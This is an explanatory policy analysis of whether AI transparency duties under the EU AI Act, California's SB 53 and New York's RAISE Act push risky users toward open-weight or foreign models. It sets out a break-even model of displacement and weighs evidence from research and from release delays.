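# Do transparency rules for AI developers push risky use toward unregulated models?

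## What the rules require and which models fall outside them

Transparency rules for AI are laws that require someone to disclose facts about an AI model, label its output, log its activity, or explain a decision it contributed to. The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages, contains all four kinds of rules. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to publish how they handle catastrophic risks. New York's similar law, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027.

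The case for such rules is that people decide better when they know a voice or video is artificial, and that outsiders can judge a developer's safety work only if they can see some of it. Critics object that people with harmful aims will escape observation by switching to a model on their own computer, a foreign service that ignores the rules, or a tool from a criminal forum.

Stated in full, the objection has four steps:

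1. A transparency rule changes something that users notice.
2. Some users with risky aims leave the services that follow the rule, and they leave because of that change.
3. Those users find another model that is good enough for what they want to do.
4. More harm follows than the rule prevents.

All four steps have to hold. If users never notice a rule, nobody leaves because of it. If the alternatives are poor, the people who leave may achieve less than they did before. Displacement is the movement of use in steps 2 and 3 from developers who are covered by a rule and comply with it to models for which nobody implements it. Some risky users may instead give up when they meet a label or a log, which is deterrence and counts in the rule's favour.

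The word "because" in step 2 matters, since people also leave commercial chatbots for reasons unrelated to transparency, such as price, confidentiality or a refusal to answer. Refusals come from a company's own safety policy or from outright bans. For example, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, banned AI systems for making realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, with effect from 2 December 2026. If someone switches to a downloaded image generator because of that ban, the switch is not evidence about the effects of labels or logs. The same applies to people who leave to avoid proving their identity. Identity checks often accompany logging, but they are a separate measure, and neither SB 53 nor the parts of the AI Act described below require them for chatbot users.

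### Disclosure duties

A disclosure duty requires a developer to publish or report facts about a model. The EU's AI Act places this duty on providers of general-purpose AI models, the versatile models behind most chatbots. The Act defines a provider as whoever develops a model or system, or has one developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. These providers must publish a summary of the content they used for training and adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law. Most must also prepare technical documentation for the EU's AI Office and for companies that build products on the model. The law firm Reed Smith notes that formal enforcement of these duties began only on 2 August 2026, a year after they first applied.

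The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* describes the law's two thresholds. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computational operations, including later fine-tuning. Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases such a model, including details such as the model's intended uses and the restrictions on them. A "large frontier developer", which together with its affiliates has annual gross revenues above $500 million, must also publish a safety framework that describes how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident, according to the National Law Review's *California’s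 SB 53* (2026).

Frontier developers must also report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The public sees little detail, because the office's yearly summaries, which start in 2027, will be anonymised, and developers may redact their published documents to protect trade secrets and security. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

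Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 and a substantially amended version on 27 March 2026, so descriptions from 2025 are out of date on several points. The law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *New York Amends the RAISE Act* that the legislature replaced a test based on computing with the $500 million revenue threshold that California uses. The legislature also cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their earlier level, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A new office within the state's Department of Financial Services will have the power to write detailed rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). As of early December 2026 the law has yet to take effect, so any response so far would be in anticipation of it.

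Ordinary users would not notice these disclosure rules. A chatbot looks the same after its developer posts a safety framework, and a person planning a fraud has no reason to care whether a summary of training data exists. The rules can affect users only indirectly, by changing what developers do. Under SB 53, as Gluck notes in *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act*, a large frontier developer must comply with its framework as well as publish it, so a written commitment to block dangerous requests might lead to firmer refusals. A developer might also withhold a model from a market to avoid the paperwork. Either change would give some users a reason to look elsewhere, but critics would also have to show that the rule caused it, which is not obvious.

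### Labelling duties

Labelling duties affect users more directly. Article 50 of the AI Act contains four, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) interpret each at length. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but national authorities will probably rely on them.

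Two of the duties apply to providers. They must design chatbots and other interactive systems so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. They must also ensure that synthetic text, images, audio and video carry a machine-readable mark, and that people exposed to the content have some way to detect it. The other two duties apply to deployers, meaning people or organisations that use an AI system under their own authority for non-private purposes. Deployers must tell people when a system is used to read their emotions or sort them by biometric traits. They must also visibly label deepfakes. The same applies to AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a human has reviewed the text and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

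Whether these rules would drive a risky user away depends on what the user wants. Someone who opens a chatbot already knows they are talking to a machine, so a notice saying so makes little difference to them. It matters more to someone like the target of an automated romance scam, and so indirectly to the scammer. The European Commission goes further for AI agents, which carry out tasks such as writing messages or making purchases. It says providers should design agents to disclose both that they are artificial and on whose behalf they act, which would certainly matter to a scammer.

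Anyone who wants to pass off a synthetic video as genuine has good reason to avoid the machine-readable mark, even though it is invisible in normal use. The marking duty does not cover source code, as the Commission confirms in its answers to common questions, *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, so it gives someone who wants help writing malicious software no reason to switch models. A mark would also matter little to someone who wants instructions for private use. The displacement argument is therefore most plausible for deception and much weaker for cyberattacks or weapons.

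The Act requires only deployers to label deepfakes visibly. A private individual who makes a deepfake and posts it on social media is not a deployer and so does not have to label it, though other laws may apply. The provider must still include an invisible mark. The exclusion does not cover people who regularly earn money from the activity or act in a trade or profession. On that wording, a full-time fraudster seems to count as a deployer who must label deepfakes for the victims, though no one expects fraudsters to comply.

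### Logging and explanation duties

If any kind of rule deters people with something to hide, it is probably logging. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" over their lifetime, according to the European Commission's *Article 12* page. Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period.

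This duty does not cover ordinary chatbot conversations. A system is high-risk if it serves as a safety component in certain regulated products, or if its intended purpose appears in Annex III to the Act. *AI Act* (Kowalski, 2026) lists the areas in that annex: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, access to essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and the administration of justice and democratic processes. A tool that ranks job applicants is a typical case. A general chatbot that answers a question about explosives is not on the list, and Article 12 does not require its provider to record the exchange. Many services keep conversations and scan them for abuse, but under their own policies or other legal duties.

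The rule that critics might be expected to fear most mainly covers employers, banks, schools and public authorities. It has not started to apply, so nobody could have observed how users respond to it. Evidence about how people react to monitoring by AI companies is at best an analogy.

The explanation duty is in Article 86, under which a person can ask a deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part an AI system played in a decision, and of the main elements of that decision. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, the duty applies only if the deployer based the decision on the output of a system listed in Annex III (except critical infrastructure systems) and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026),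 from the European consumer organisation BEUC, covers decisions about credit, insurance, jobs and housing.

The person who receives the explanation did not choose the AI system and cannot switch to another. The bank or employer has a motive to avoid giving the explanation, but switching models does not help. A bank that runs a downloaded model on its own servers is still a deployer and still owes the explanation. It could hide its use of AI, or its staff could quietly paste applications into a consumer chatbot, and either would be a real loss of oversight. Critics usually describe a different case, in which a criminal uses a model on a laptop.

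### The dates after the Digital Omnibus

The Digital Omnibus on AI appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and entered into force on 27 July. It postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties but kept the general start date of 2 August 2026, when most of the Act was due to apply. The European Parliament and Council postponed the high-risk duties because technical standards were late and several governments had not set up the authorities to supervise them.

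| Duty | Who bears it | Applies from | Would an ordinary user notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training-data summary and copyright policy (EU) | Provider of a general-purpose model | 2 August 2025; for models on the market before then, 2 August 2027 | No |
| Safety framework, transparency report, incident reports (California) | Frontier developers, some duties only for large ones | 1 January 2026 | No |
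| Risk documents and incident reports (New York) | Frontier developers, most duties only for large ones | 1 January 2027 | No |
| Notice that one is dealing with AI (EU) | Provider | 2 August 2026 | Yes, though chatbot users usually know |
| Machine-readable mark (EU) | Provider | 2 August 2026; for systems on the market before then, 2 December 2026 | Only with a detection tool |
| Visible label on deepfakes and some public-interest text (EU) | Professional deployer | 2 August 2026 | Yes |
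| Event logs (EU) | Provider and deployer of a high-risk system | 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses; 2 August 2028 for regulated products | Rarely |
| Explanation of a decision (EU) | Deployer of an Annex III system | 2 August 2026 on paper | Only a person who asks for one |

The date in the last row, for the Article 86 right to an explanation, did not formally change, although many summaries treat everything about high-risk AI as postponed. The legislators moved the dates for Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. In practice, though, hardly anyone can probably enforce the right before December 2027. It depends on a high-risk system, and the provisions that classify systems as high-risk are in Section 1 of Chapter III, which does not apply to Annex III uses until 2 December 2027. The amended Article 111 supports this reading. If a high-risk system is already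 on the market on that date, the Act binds its operators only once they significantly change its design, with a separate deadline of August 2030 for systems meant for public authorities. A claimant could argue that the right is enforceable sooner because Annex III is already part of the law, and only a court could settle the point.

Article 111 also means logging will be adopted slowly. A recruitment tool sold before December 2027 does not need to keep the logs the Act requires until its maker substantially changes the design.

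These dates seriously limit the evidence on displacement. Visible labels have been compulsory for four months, and marks on the output of older systems for a few days. Studies from before August 2026 could measure the effect of voluntary labels, but not the effect of either requirement.

### Open-weight, closed and outside models

An AI model consists largely of its weights, the numbers that training produces. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can download the model, run it without contacting the developer, and alter it. A modified model here means a copy of an open-weight model with its safeguards removed. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private, and people can use the model only through the developer's own service or a host it has licensed.

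A model is outside the rules when it is used in a setting where nobody carries out the rule in question, so its status depends more on the setting than on the file. An open-weight model can therefore be inside the rules, although discussions of displacement often treat "open-weight" and "unregulated" as the same thing. For example, a law-abiding European company that runs a chatbot on an open-weight model must tell users that they are talking to AI and must mark the output, but the same model is outside those rules when someone runs it on a private laptop.

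The AI Act exempts some open-source AI, but the exemption works differently for systems and for models. A system is a usable product, such as a chatbot or an image generator. Article 2(12) exempts systems released under free and open-source licences unless they are high-risk, fall under one of the Act's prohibitions, or are covered by Article 50, which contains the labelling duties. Anyone who offers an open-source image generator in the EU must therefore apply the machine-readable mark, just as a closed competitor must.

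The exemption removes part of the disclosure duty for general-purpose models. Under the Act's preamble, a developer qualifies by releasing the model under a free and open-source licence and publishing its weights and information on its architecture and use (*Recital 104*, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya). An open-weight model may well not qualify if its developer restricts what people may do with it. Developers who qualify need not prepare most of the technical documentation, on the theory that an open release already shows much of what it would contain. They must still publish the training-data summary and have a copyright policy because, as the law firm Slaughter and May explains in *What do the open source exemptions for GPAI models mean for you*, open weights do not necessarily reveal the data used to train them.

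The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk. The Act presumes such risk when training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, so the most capable open-weight models are the least likely to benefit. SB 53's definition of "deploy" has no comparable exemption. It includes making a frontier model available to others for modification and copying, which seems to cover publishing its weights.

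The one real gap concerns models released on their own. The European Commission considers that Article 50 applies to providers of AI systems but not to those who supply only a component, including a bare model. It encourages developers to build marking into the model itself but cannot require this under that article. A laboratory that publishes only the weights of an image model therefore has no duty to mark the model's output. A start-up that builds an app on those weights and offers it to Europeans becomes the provider of a system and does have that duty. A hobbyist who downloads the weights and makes pictures at home has no duty to label them, and no company is involved that could add a mark. A fraudster can also use the weights to make pictures without a company adding a mark.

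Providers have to follow Article 50 wherever they are based if they put a system on the EU market, and in principle also if people use its output there. According to the Commission, incidental, unforeseeable or unauthorised use of the output should not by itself bring a provider under these duties if it never offered its system in the EU. A foreign chatbot that Europeans reach by disguising their location may therefore have no duties under Article 50, while one that openly sells subscriptions in Europe and leaves out the marks is breaking the law, though both are equally useful to someone who wants an unmarked video.

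## What theory predicts: when displacement outweighs the benefit of a rule

The objection's fourth step, that more harm follows than the rule prevents, comes down to arithmetic. Take the risky uses of a covered service, meaning the requests that people with harmful aims make to a developer who follows the rule. Before the rule, each such use causes expected harm h0. Afterwards, a use that stays on the service causes h1, and a use that moves to an outside model, where nobody carries out the rule, causes hu. Call the share of risky use that moves m (the displacement share) and the share that stops altogether q (deterrence). Harm per original use becomes:

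(1 − m − q) × h1 + m × hu

The rule does good if this comes to less than h0. When hu exceeds h1, that puts a ceiling on displacement:

m < (h0 − h1 + q × h1) / (hu − h1)

The top of the fraction is the harm the rule would prevent if nobody moved. The bottom is the extra harm from each use that moves when it could have stayed. The numbers below are invented and only illustrate how far the ceiling shifts.

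| Case | h0 | h1 | hu | q | Break-even displacement share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful rule, dangerous outside models | 1 | 0.7 | 1.5 | 0.05 | About 42% |
| Rule that barely helps | 1 | 0.98 | 1.5 | 0.05 | About 13% |
| Useful rule, weak outside models | 1 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.05 | None: moving lowers harm |

In the first case, more than two in five risky uses would have to move before the rule did net damage, even though each use that moves does 50% more harm than it did before the rule. In the second case, much less displacement would cancel the rule's benefit, and most of the margin comes from deterrence. Without deterrence (q = 0), less than 4% of risky use could move before the rule did net damage. In the third case, displacement reduces harm, to 0.645 if a fifth of risky use moves, compared with 0.665 if none does.

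hu can also fall in a middle range, such as 0.9, where outside use is more harmful than use under the rule but less harmful than use before it. Displacement then reduces the rule's benefit but cannot cancel it, because harm would be lower than before even if everyone left. Provided the rule does not itself make the covered service more dangerous, it can backfire only if hu is greater than h0/(1 − q), or about 1.05 in these examples. Critics therefore have to show that people do more damage on outside models than they did on the covered service before the rule, not just that outside models are unmonitored.

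The same dependence appears in pollution regulation. In *Incomplete Environmental Regulation, Imperfect Competition, and Emissions Leakage*, Fowlie (2008) analysed rules that cover only some of an industry's plants. If the exempt plants are dirtier than the regulated ones, total emissions can be higher than with no rule. Exempting cleaner plants, however, can produce lower emissions than regulating every plant.

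Work on banking shows that more displacement does not always mean more harm. Plantin (2014), in *Shadow Banking and Bank Capital Regulation*, modelled banks that respond to stricter capital requirements by moving loans to markets the regulator cannot monitor, and concluded that tightening the requirements raises total risk. Begenau and Landvoigt, in *Financial Regulation in a Quantitative Model of the Modern Banking System*, used a model calibrated to US data and also found that stricter rules enlarge the unregulated sector, but that the financial system becomes safer overall. One reason is that regulated banks lose a subsidy, so unregulated banks face less competitive pressure to take risks.

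The break-even model covers only risky use. h1 does not include the benefit to a voter who recognises a deepfake because an honest campaign labelled it, and the model also omits the money companies spend on compliance.

### What moves each quantity

The share of risky use that moves to unregulated models depends first on whether the rule hinders risky users in a way they notice, as a machine-readable mark hinders someone faking a video.

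Gomes (2026) gives a current version of the displacement argument in *The Open-Weight Paradox*. He argues that when governments restrict access to AI without offering a supervised alternative, demand moves to informal channels and offshore providers, and that some people who want to evade oversight will leave even if the alternative is good. His evidence includes chip smuggling under US export controls and employees who use chatbots their employers prohibit. Export controls and workplace bans restrict access, which burdens people much more than a notice or a label does. His evidence shows that people get around such barriers, but not how many would leave over a transparency rule.

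A user weighs the burden of staying with a regulated model against the price and trouble of moving to an unregulated one. Gomes cites Stanford's AI Index, which found that the price of running a model at the level of GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. Free programs such as Ollama and LM Studio run compressed models on consumer hardware.

The best open-weight models are harder to use. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, written jointly by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, that running and fine-tuning the largest ones takes substantial computing power and expertise. They expect misuse of those models to come mainly from well-resourced actors. Moving to an open-weight model is therefore easier for someone who can make do with a small or old one than for someone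 who needs the best.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove an open-weight model's safeguards. However, only one person has to remove them because, as Tse and colleagues observe, anyone can pass on a modified model once it exists. Later users need only find and run it.

A risky user can also stay with the service and evade the rule. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) note in *Mapping AI Policy* that determined people can remove watermarks. Someone who generates a video on a covered service and then removes the watermark does not count towards m, but the rule has not made that use safer. Easy evasion therefore weakens both the case that a rule causes displacement and the case for the rule.

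Outside models are often less capable than the best closed ones, which lowers hu by an amount that depends on the task (the evidence on misuse helps show how large the gap is). The loss of records raises hu. Tse and colleagues stress that after releasing weights, a developer can no longer see patterns of abuse or trace an incident to its source. With invented numbers again, suppose a covered service's monitoring stops half of all harmful attempts in time. Moving to an outside model with no monitoring then reduces harm only if that model is less than half as useful for those attempts.

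Most of that monitoring is voluntary, so if a label drives someone away, society could lose records that no transparency rule required. The loss is not always total, because some people run open-weight models on a commercial host, and the host knows which model they are using and could cooperate with the developer.

### Who leaves first

The formula treats all risky uses alike, but they differ. If a tenth of risky users make half of the risky requests and only they leave, the displacement share is 50%, although 90% of risky users stayed. Counting users instead of requests would give a share of 10%, well below the ceiling for the first case in the table, even though the rule had made things worse.

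Even a count of uses can mislead if the people who leave do more harm per use. Suppose determined offenders account for 20% of risky uses, with a harm of 3 each, and casual users account for 80%, with a harm of 0.5 each, so the average is still 1. Suppose also that the rule cuts harm per use on the service by 30% for both groups, outside models raise it by 50%, and casual users give up 5% of the original uses. If every determined offender leaves and no casual user does, only 20% of use has moved, well below the break-even share of 42%. Yet total harm rises from 1 to about 1.16, because the uses that moved accounted for 60% of the original harm. The best measure of m would weight each use by its likely harm. Nobody is likely to have such data, but a count of risky uses comes closer than a count of accounts.

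Determined people will probably be the first to switch to unregulated models. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, modelled a related choice, whether a laboratory should release a model's weights or keep the model behind a controlled service. In his model, sophisticated adversaries such as state agencies and organised criminals find a substitute for a withheld model at a constant rate, for example by stealing weights, buying access through an intermediary or using a foreign release. Defenders, such as the volunteers who maintain software, find one at a different rate. At illustrative rates of 0.95 and 0.70 a year, which Commey did not estimate, an adversary has a 61% chance of having a substitute within one year and a defender has a 50% chance. Opportunists may have almost no chance.

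Commey's main result is that restriction gives adversaries more time with the capability than defenders if and only if adversaries find substitutes faster. Even then, restriction may be better, because release also gives opportunists the capability. In a simplified version of the model, release can be better when the rate of substitution is above a threshold, but if casual misuse is severe enough, restriction is better at any rate. Commey also shows that safeguards experts can remove may still be worth having, if the casual misuse they deter outweighs the nuisance to legitimate users. The same reasoning would apply to a label or a log that only casual offenders take seriously.

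The conclusions of such models depend heavily on their inputs. When Commey tried 2,048 combinations of assumptions, controlled access was the best policy in 7.7% of them when the assumptions varied within narrow ranges and in 32.3% when the ranges were wide.

Social media provides some evidence that the people who leave differ from those who stay. In *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?*, Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues (2020) followed two communities, r/Incels and r/The_Donald, that set up their own websites after the discussion site Reddit banned or restricted them. r/Incels had 18,088 users in the 120 days before its ban, and its successor had 2,270 in the 120 days after, about an eighth as many. Those users still wrote more posts, about 411,000 compared with 358,000 before. However, a statistical analysis of daily activity around the move found that posting fell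 in both communities. It also found that the people who moved had already been more active on Reddit, and that posts from the r/The_Donald community became more toxic. Because a ban leaves a community no option to stay, the study cannot show how many people would leave over a label, only that those who do leave may be unusual.

The riskiest users are not always the first to leave. In Plantin's banking model, the safest loans move, because buyers in an unmonitored market worry less about what the bank is hiding. Something similar could happen with AI if logs mostly drive away law firms and hospitals that want confidentiality. Many of the most capable offenders may also have left covered services long ago. A rule cannot displace someone who already works on an outside model, so m is zero for that group.

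### Marginal risk

hu depends partly on what an outside model lets someone do that they could not do anyway. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) calls this marginal risk, which it defines as the additional risk that open-weight models create compared with closed models, older technology such as web search, or some other stated baseline. In its six-step framework, an analyst first identifies the threat and who would carry it out, then describes the risk that exists without open models and the defences already in place. The analyst then presents the evidence that open models add to the risk, assesses how easily society could defend against the added risk, and states the remaining uncertainties and assumptions.

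Kapoor and colleagues checked seven studies of misuse against these steps and found the analysis incomplete in six. Those six studies do not, by themselves, establish that open models raise the risk, though Kapoor and colleagues note that incomplete analysis does not make them wrong.

They judged the marginal risk low in their first example, automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had tools for the job, defenders could use the same models, and a closed service would struggle to tell an attacker from a security researcher. They judged it considerable in their second example, sexual images of real people made without their consent. Someone can fine-tune an open image model to depict a particular person, and people with no expertise can then use it on a laptop or phone, whereas a closed service can refuse. In the break-even model, hu is close to h1 for software flaws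 and far above it for sexual images.

The cybersecurity conclusion dates from February 2024 and assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools. AI has become far more capable since then, so the example is now more useful as an illustration of the method than as a finding. The framework also has acknowledged limits, since it does not weigh risks against the benefits of openness and cannot cover threats that nobody has thought of.

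Marginal risk is easily confused with displacement. Marginal risk is the risk an open model adds compared with a world without that model. To measure displacement, we assume the open model exists either way and compare its risky use with and without the rule. An open image generator may add greatly to the number of abusive images, but only the images that people moved there to make because of the rule count against the rule.

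### How exemptions change what developers release

The analysis so far has assumed a fixed supply of outside models. But developers also respond to rules, and the AI Act gives them some reason to publish weights, because it exempts qualifying open-source models from most of the technical documentation requirements. *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) treats this incentive as a game between a "generalist" company, which has built a general-purpose model, and a "specialist" company, which may adapt it for a particular use.

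A regulator first announces how open a model must be to earn the exemption, and the penalty, or compliance cost, for falling short. The two companies then bargain over how to split revenue. Next, the generalist picks a level of openness between 0 (no release) and 1 (everything public and unrestricted). Finally, the specialist decides how much to improve the model. Openness makes improvement cheaper and shifts the cost of running the model to the specialist. The generalist loses licence fees but gains a better reputation. Qiu and colleagues assume that each improvement costs more than the last, and that both companies look ahead and maximise their own returns.

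Working backwards from the specialist's decision, they find the penalty p at which the generalist is indifferent between staying closed and opening just enough to qualify:

p = θ × (δ + α0/α1 − ε − c) × α1

Here θ is the openness threshold, δ is the generalist's share of revenue from a closed model, α0 and α1 are the model's performance before and after the specialist's work, ε is the reputational gain, and c is the cost of running the model. The generalist keeps the model closed unless the penalty is at least the revenue it would give up plus the cost of preparing the release, minus the reputational gain and the savings on hosting, all in proportion to how much openness the regulator demands.

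The outcome depends on the penalty, the threshold and how good the model is. If the threshold is too demanding relative to the penalty, the generalist pays the penalty and keeps the model closed, which leaves both companies worse off without making the model more open. If the penalty and threshold are both extreme, the generalist withdraws from the market. When the model is weak, a well-chosen rule can leave both companies better off, because the specialist improves the model enough to increase total revenue. When the model is strong, the generalist loses valuable licence fees by opening it, so the specialist benefits at the generalist's expense.

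This suggests that displacement could happen without users noticing anything. A disclosure duty with an open-source exemption could increase the number of downloadable models, which would make it easier for users to leave a covered service for some other reason. The effect is probably small for the most capable models, because their developers have the most revenue to lose and the AI Act denies the exemption to models with systemic risk. It may matter more for weaker models, some of which are good enough to make abusive images. Qiu and colleagues do not include misuse or competition between several generalists, and they say that a regulator would have to consider safety separately. Their result therefore covers which models developers release, but not the harm that follows.

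*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025), by three of the four researchers, shows that a rule can backfire even if no one switches to an unregulated model. In the paper, a regulator sets a minimum level of safety for specialists only. The generalist then spends less on safety because it knows the specialist must make up any shortfall. If the minimum is low, the finished product can be less safe than with no rule, which corresponds to h1 rising above h0 in the break-even model. Suitable minimums for both companies avoid the problem.

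The game is about spending on safety, so applying it to transparency is an extrapolation. The AI Act does not require the supplier of a bare model to mark its output, so a laboratory might leave marking to the companies that build on its model. People who download the weights directly would then get a model with no built-in marking.

### Arbitrage between countries

Companies can also choose where to offer a service and which country's rules to obey. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold describe this as a game that begins inside one country. The government decides whether to regulate, and companies then comply or evade. If they evade, the government either steps up enforcement or tolerates it, and companies may eventually leave the market. The game can end with no rule, general compliance, partial evasion, or the exit of some companies. Compliance is more likely when evasion costs more than obeying,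 or when companies fear harsher rules later.

Partial evasion helps risky users most, because they can switch to a service that ignores the rule without needing new hardware or skills. Withdrawal is harder to judge, because it removes a covered service for everybody, and the service's former users may well go to a competitor that complies.

The three then add other countries to the analysis, which compete for investment and national advantage while companies play them off against each other. The full article, *AI regulation* (2025), draws on the history of competition policy, privacy law, intellectual property and cloud computing. Its main conclusion is that governments face a trade-off between regulatory arbitrage and fragmentation. Companies exploit any differences between rules that governments tolerate, but if each government insists on its own rules, companies have to build separate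 products or abandon markets.

Arbitrage would also shrink if governments agreed on common rules, or if one large market set a standard that companies adopted everywhere, as Apple did with USB-C chargers after the EU required them. Lancieri and colleagues consider both unlikely for AI in the near term, because governments see it as a matter of security and economic power. They expect countries to set their own rules on the issues that matter most to them and cooperate selectively on others. Rules have converged on a small scale within the United States, where New York adopted California's revenue threshold.

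If the framework is right, foreign services that ignore a country's transparency rules will remain easy to find. But the framework is qualitative. It doesn't estimate how many companies would evade a rule or model users' decisions, so it cannot predict what share of use would be displaced. It also deals with companies that serve a market, whereas downloaded weights keep working on a user's computer even after the company that made them has complied with the rule, evaded it or left the market.

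## Records of developers: delayed releases, compliance and refusal to sign

If a company kept its model out of Europe because of a transparency rule, some people who would have used it might instead use a model that nobody oversees, without ever noticing the rule.

### Delayed and withheld releases

The most direct evidence on whether this happens is *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a 2026 study from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. It covers 375 releases of large language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Compared with the United States, the companies delayed or withheld 11% of releases in the EU and 7% in the UK, or roughly 41 and 26 releases. The sum is close to the 68 cases that the researchers tried to explain, so the study seems to count a model twice if it came late to both markets.

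The researchers attributed 56 of the 68 cases mainly to regulation and nine mainly to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power, missing language support or a product that wasn't ready. Data protection law was the main regulatory obstacle, especially where it concerned training on personal data, and models that handle images, audio or live video faced more problems than text models. The UK and the EU have broadly similar data protection laws, but GovAI thinks the EU figure is higher because EU regulators enforced the law more aggressively and took longer to explain how it applies to language models.

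Delays attributed to data protection law are mostly not evidence about transparency rules. That law does include duties to inform people, but a company that is unsure whether it may train on personal data cannot fix the problem by publishing a document. GovAI found no strong evidence that any other regulation, including the AI Act, caused a delay or a non-release. But according to Markeviciute (2026), in *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*, companies commonly cite the AI Act, as well as data protection and the EU's competition rules for large platforms, when a product reaches Europe late. For language models, the release record gives little support to the claim that the AI Act causes delays.

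The study's timing weakens this reassuring result. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models applied during only the last ten months of the data, and the European Commission could not enforce them until August 2026, after the data end. Until then, a company that disliked the disclosure duty could release its model without publishing the summary, which was easier than leaving Europe. Several large developers did this (see below). The lack of withdrawals before August 2026 is therefore weak evidence of what companies will do now that they can be fined.

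The researchers also had to infer the most likely reason for each delay from public sources. Where they attribute a delay to regulation, they do so tentatively, and they mean that regulation was the primary cause but not necessarily the only one. Companies have some incentive to blame regulators for delays their own engineers caused, which would inflate the figure of 56. The percentages also give a minor model the same weight as a flagship.

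There was little delay for the most capable models. The UK never had to wait for the model that ranked highest at the time on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of overall ability. The EU waited once, when the web app for Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus arrived 71 days late. But European developers could use the model through Anthropic's programming interface on the same day as Americans, so someone in Europe with technical skills and bad intentions had no need to look for an unregulated substitute.

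Delays also became rarer over time. GovAI found no case in the first five months of 2026 in which a company delayed or withheld a publicly released model in the EU or the UK. Companies restricted a few models to selected organisations, and US export controls led Anthropic to withdraw two models. GovAI suggests that American security policy may now be a greater barrier to European access than regulation is.

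Meta had the highest rate of the four companies, at about 26% of its releases in the EU and 15% in the UK. It has published the weights of many of its models. *Free, Open, and Untouchable?* (Cerqueira Da Costa, 2026), a guest article for the magazine Euro Prospects, cites Meta's refusal to release certain Llama models officially in the EU as an example of the limits of European law. Meta withheld the models to avoid the cost of meeting its data protection obligations, but Europeans could still easily get them from download sites such as Ollama, with no official release for regulators to supervise. Of everything in the release record, this comes closest to displacement, but data protection law caused it. Nobody seems to have counted how many Europeans downloaded the models or studied what they did with them.

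### What small firms report

GovAI's data cover four very large companies. In 2025, the App Association, a trade group for small technology firms, surveyed small firms about regulation. *Europe's AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds* (Jones, 2025) reports that nearly 60% of the small European firms surveyed said regulation had delayed their product development, compared with 44% of small American firms. A third of the European developers had removed or downgraded features to comply, largely with requirements on data handling and safety checks, while 60% had made no such changes.

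The American figure is more informative because the United States had no broad federal AI law, yet 44% of its small firms reported delays. Something specific to Europe could therefore explain at most the gap of about 16 percentage points, and that gap covers regulation of every kind. The AI Act's first disclosure duties were about two months old when the results appeared, and they apply to developers of general-purpose models, which few small app makers build.

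The App Association published the results itself, and Jones mentions no outside funder. Its president, Morgan Reed, used them to argue that Europe should "take a pause". The numbers could still be right, but firms that feel burdened may be more willing to answer such a survey, and a manager can sincerely blame a rule for a delay that had several causes. The survey is decent evidence that many small firms experience regulation as a burden, but it cannot show that a product would have come out sooner without a particular rule, and it did not track what customers did. If a small company's chatbot arrives three months late, most of its customers will presumably use ChatGPT, which is also a covered service, in the meantime.

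### Who signed the labelling code

Withdrawal is rare so far, but compliance is uneven, so someone who wants an unmarked video has a choice of services. The Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-generated Content has the longest public list of companies that promise to follow the labelling duties. Independent experts drafted the code, and the European Commission published it in June 2026. Section 1 sets out how providers should mark synthetic content and make it detectable, and Section 2 covers how deployers should label deepfakes and certain texts.

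About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July, and about half of them were small and recent companies. The European Commission's list has since grown to 95 names for Section 1 and 192 for Section 2, with many organisations on both. Most of the Section 2 signatories have little to do with displacement. They include newspapers, marketing agencies, Lufthansa and the National Bank of Romania, which are promising to label what they publish themselves. The most relevant signatories are companies whose tools other people use to make content. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Mistral signed Section 1, as did Black Forest Labs, which makes image models, and Synthesia, which makes video avatars.

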